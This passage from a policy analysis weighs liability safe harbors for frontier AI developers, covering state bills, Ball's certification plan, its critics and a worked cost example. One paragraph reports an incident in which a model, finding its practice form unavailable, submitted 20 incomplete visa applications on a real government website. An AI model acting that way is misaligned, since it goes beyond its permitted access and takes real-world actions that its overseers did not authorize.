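By May, OpenAI was distancing itself from the shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report from the newsletter Transformer that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor". Niedermeyer said the company had backed the bill to help align state rules with emerging national standards and had been silent about liability. That explanation came after a public outcry, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI had wanted the protection, but her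 statement shows that the company no longer thought the shield worth defending in public.

SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the state's bill on compulsory audits, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). SB 315 also requires safety disclosures, but private citizens cannot sue over violations, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains, so enforcement is up to state officials.

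### Protection for reporting incidents

In November 2026 the White House considered a different kind of protection, for companies that report safety incidents to the government. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met on the 12th. An unnamed official said the task force had urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The reasoning was that agencies' existing thresholds for acting on cybersecurity incidents may be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

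A month earlier, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during tests, the task force had instead demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delays (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

The new approach was still only advice in mid-November. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, describes a discussion of possible approaches but no adopted rule or new legal protection. According to the article, the task force wanted to reassure banks, energy companies and emergency services that report attacks, so it is unclear how much AI developers would benefit.

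Relief from regulatory liability would also not stop private lawsuits, because an agency's decision not to fine a company that reports an incident does not cancel an injured person's tort claim. The report might even help the claimant if a court admitted it as evidence. Leaving private lawsuits available fits the administration's broader position, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build.

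Regulatory relief could still be useful for incidents that injure nobody. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one that Anthropic disclosed. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so there was no obvious victim to sue. A company in that position might still fear a regulator. Anthropic reported the incident anyway, which suggests that some developers will disclose near misses without a promise of leniency.

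The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from liability for certain kinds of cybersecurity monitoring and information sharing, such as passing on the technical signs of an attack. It covers the sharing itself, so it would not protect a developer whose carelessness had allowed the attack. EconoTimes reports that the law is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

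## Would a safe harbor weaken the incentive to prevent misuse?

A safe harbor would probably weaken the incentive to prevent misuse if courts make careless developers pay for most of the harm they enable. If victims rarely sue or rarely win, it removes little of that incentive and might lead developers to do safety work they would otherwise skip. Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse, while the critics think they are one of the main reasons developers take care.

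### Ball's case against misuse suits

Ball accepts that developers should bear some of the cost of misuse, and that tort law suits many other harms from AI. But Ball objects to letting courts set the standard of care for building frontier models. Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform, like the telephone network or electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company can be liable if its neglected lines start a fire, but not because a customer misused electricity.

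Ball also argues that foreseeability, which normally limits negligence claims, would do little to limit them here, because people use intelligence in everything they do. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything customers did with their new intelligence, the business would soon fail.

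Ball's other arguments concern how litigation works:

- Plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone deployed it harmfully, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.
- Judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in cases that reached them by chance. One bad ruling could cost American developers months in their competition with China.
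- Developers of open-weight models would face something close to strict liability, because a plaintiff could always point to a safeguard that works only on a closed model.
- Only about half the money awarded in tort suits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury program.

### Is AI like electricity?

The comparison with a power company is weakest for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and ban the people who make them, whereas a power company cannot tell a burglar's drill from a carpenter's. Ball's own list of tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility includes monitoring use and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. Ball also imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day, and calls it unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and taxpayers.

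Electricity is a closer match for open-weight models, which the developer cannot monitor after release. But the developer still decides whether to release them. Ball also concedes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Those industries got their protection along with mandatory rules, so the comparison supports compulsory oversight at least as well as it supports Ball's voluntary certificates.

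The argument from foreseeability works better against strict liability than against negligence. Under negligence, the seller of the magic water would be liable only for skipping a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. Under negligence law, a judge could dismiss such a case by ruling that the developer owed no duty. A court could also weigh an open-weight model's benefits, such as helping defenders find security flaws, before deciding whether its release was careless.

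Ball's argument about uncertainty is stronger. If almost any misuse is foreseeable, more cases will depend on what a jury considers reasonable. A developer cannot know that in advance, whereas a certifier would publish its standards beforehand.

### The critics' case

The critics start from the premise that liability makes companies pay for carelessness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts argued that this gives a developer a financial reason to test its products and monitor for new risks. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week. An immunity that ended suits early could keep courts from ever testing such allegations.

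The argument also depends on the premise that a certificate sets a fixed minimum. The committee's analysts said SB 813 would require developers "to do just enough" to become and remain certified, and that no certifier could anticipate every risk of a complex system. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that if a certifier set inadequate standards, injured people would lose their rights because of the certifier's mistake. Certifiers can tighten their standards, and the faster they do so, the weaker this premise is.

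The critics conclude that a shield removes the reason to exceed the minimum or respond to new dangers. This objection was strong against the March 2025 text of SB 813, which protected all conduct except intentional misconduct. The committee's analysts pointed out that companies using certified models would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might help prove intent. A coalition including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) warned that the bill would protect the developer of an armed drone that accidentally shot down an airliner.

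These examples are much less damaging to Ball's plan, which would not protect reckless developers or cover a drone's own mistake. The plan would mainly weaken the incentive to take precautions that the certificate doesn't require and that a developer could skip without being grossly negligent. For instance, a developer might take three weeks to fix a flaw that it could have fixed in three days. It would still have some reason to hurry, because it could lose customers or its certificate.

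While SB 813 still had its broad liability shield, a group of AI experts from academia and civil society supported it in a letter that the committee quotes. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up, and that the bill would encourage companies to meet state-of-the-art requirements. In the quoted passage, they defended the certification scheme but didn't explain why the shield had to be so broad.

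In *Your AI Breaks It?*, which is about AI liability generally, the law professor Weil argues that even ordinary negligence law is too lenient. If a developer does all the standard tests and someone then bypasses the safeguards to run a huge scam, Weil expects the developer to escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil therefore wants strict liability. The same reasoning counts against a certificate based on current best practice, because best practice may not be good enough.

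Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release of a dangerous model negligent even if no known precaution would have made it safe. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because a developer captures only part of the benefit its models bring to society, and might withhold useful ones if it had to pay for all the harm. But Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits alone are not enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

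### When a shield helps and when it hurts

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a developer can choose among three levels of care against misuse:

- no safeguards, which cost nothing and leave an expected harm of $100 million;
- certified safeguards, which cost $10 million and leave $60 million;
- thorough safeguards, which cost $30 million and leave $20 million.

Thorough care is best for society, because its total cost, including the remaining harm, is only $50 million. Suppose courts require it, so that a developer that takes thorough care pays no damages and a careless one pays a share of the harm, q. If q is one half, a developer with no safeguards expects to pay $50 million in damages.

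Without a shield, thorough care costs the developer $30 million, certified care costs $10 million plus $60 million times q, and having no safeguards costs $100 million times q. The developer chooses thorough care if q is above 1/3, certified care if q is between 1/4 and 1/3, and no safeguards if q is below 1/4.

If certified developers are immune from liability, certified care costs a total of $10 million, so the developer chooses it whenever q is above 1/10. The developer never chooses thorough care, which would cost another $20 million and bring no further legal benefit.

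Suppose a stricter certificate requires safeguards that cost $20 million and leave $40 million in expected harm. The developer now seeks certification only if q is above 1/5. The table gives the remaining expected harm in millions of dollars.

| Share of harm a careless developer pays (q) | No shield | Shield for $10 million safeguards | Shield for $20 million safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
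| 1/10 to 1/5 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 1/5 to 1/4 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Above 1/3 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Shielding the developer from liability if it adopts the $10 million safeguards triples expected harm when courts are effective, but cuts it by 40 percent when q is between 1/10 and 1/4. When q is between 1/4 and 1/3, the shield does not change the developer's behavior, but victims lose the compensation they would have received.

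If the certificate required thorough care and courts never made mistakes, the shield would change nothing, because a thorough developer would already escape liability. But if a thorough developer still expected to lose $5 million to mistaken verdicts, it would take thorough care without a shield only when q was above 5/12. A shield would lower that threshold back to 1/3. This is the best version of Ball's argument about unpredictable juries, and it supports a demanding certificate.

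The example also shows why the plan needs lawsuits to remain a threat. The policy writer Leicht objects in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that legislators would have to preserve a liability system that Ball considers unreasonable, because developers would have little reason to join the plan if that system improved. Leicht also doubts that the plan would influence a developer that expects its next system to transform the world, since it might not worry about later lawsuits.

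### How much would careless developers pay?

Nobody has measured q for AI misuse. It is probably lower than for a model's own errors, because a criminal comes between the developer and the victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. A victim who does know must still show that better safeguards would have prevented the theft. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so q could rise as cases accumulate. But if the criminal used an open-weight model, the victim may have no usage records to show which one.

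A company can pay for only a very small share of the harm from the largest catastrophes, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of the catastrophe. An advanced program lowers the risk to 0.5 percent for $50 million, and a comprehensive one lowers it to 0.1 percent for $200 million. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence standard gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the better programs, since careful companies can escape liability.

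The numbers only partly support this. With the basic program, the developer's expected loss is 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would pay $50 million for it to avoid a total cost of $60 million. But it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive program, even though that program would reduce society's expected loss by $1.8 billion compared with the basic one.

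Weil's answer is punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that show a much larger one could easily have happened. This depends on having enough near misses. With 1,000 for every catastrophe, courts could charge developers for a risk 1,000 times as large as the greatest insurable harm, but Weil concedes that with only ten, the incentive would probably be too weak.

A liability shield would give a developer little reason to prepare for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. It could help indirectly, though, if the developer sought certification to avoid thousands of ordinary fraud suits and the certifier also required safeguards against biological weapons.

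Lawsuits can also discourage a company from learning about its own risks. Ramakrishnan explains that test results can help a plaintiff prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. This is especially worrying in AI because companies hold so much of the expertise. A shield might make developers more willing to investigate, but an exception for recklessness would still discourage them somewhat, since an internal warning is the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove recklessness. Ohio's bill partly addresses this with a duty to report new risks.

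### Evidence from medicine and nuclear power

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether weaker liability makes people less careful. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages for noneconomic harm, such as pain and suffering, between 2003 and 2005. They compared hospitals' adverse event rates in those states with rates in states that did not adopt caps. Patient safety gradually declined after the caps took effect.

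Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a more reassuring result in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members could. The immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 percent without measurably harming patients.

These studies support the critics' first premise only tentatively, and they don't test Ball's bargain, because neither the caps nor the military immunity required hospitals to earn a certificate in return. Hospitals perform the same procedures thousands of times and usually know whom they have injured, while AI misuse is more varied and harder to trace. The size of any effect on hospitals is therefore a poor guide to the effect on developers.

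Nuclear power is a closer parallel for catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. But Congress combined the nuclear cap with compulsory safety regulation, so the industry's record does not show that a cap would lead companies to adopt standards voluntarily. Weil rejects the model for AI, arguing that a cap may help compensate victims but does little to prevent a catastrophe.

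### Alternatives to a shield

Treating compliance as evidence, as California now does, preserves the incentive to exceed the certifier's standards but offers developers little in return.

Ball's optional ceiling on immunity would shield developers from liability for smaller harms, which they can afford to pay for, and leave them liable for disasters, where liability is less effective because they could go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance could help by guaranteeing some money for victims and giving insurers a reason to inspect developers. The main difficulty is pricing it, since a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways.

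Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider a penalty instead of a reward, so that a developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not hired independent evaluators. If developers without certified safeguards paid double damages in the invented example, they would adopt at least certified safeguards whenever q was above 1/14, and would still choose thorough ones whenever q was above 1/3. The penalty works better than the shield in both weak and effective courts, but double damages would not deter a bankrupt company, and developers would surely oppose the idea.

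Mandatory audits would cover developers that would not volunteer for them in exchange for a liability shield. If the law required certified safeguards and left liability in place, developers in the example would always adopt at least those safeguards, and would choose thorough care when q was above 1/3. The results would depend on how well the government enforced the requirement. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but now favors compulsory oversight because dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

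Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act of October 2026 would instead impose strict liability, so even a thorough developer would have to pay for the remaining harm. In the example, developers would therefore take thorough care only if q was above 1/2. But q would probably rise, because victims would not have to prove carelessness.

### Does Ball still want a full shield?

Ball's later draft of a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, does not seek a safe harbor. In it, Ball describes tort law as "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to governing AI. The bill would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years to publish their safety frameworks. It would also block some new state rules for developers for three years, while preserving the states' common law.

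The draft reflects Ball's earlier concerns in a milder form. It directs courts to consider how a developer distributed its model and who had material control over the system when the harm occurred. Both factors could help the developer of an open-weight model that a criminal misused. But by its terms, the section creates no defense and no presumption for or against liability.

This is a change of emphasis from the April 2025 paper, which called tort law ill-suited to frontier development. It may not be a complete reversal, because the draft compares tort law with static rules and licensing, not with private certification. Still, a developer that met all of the draft's disclosure requirements could be sued for negligence over misuse just as before.
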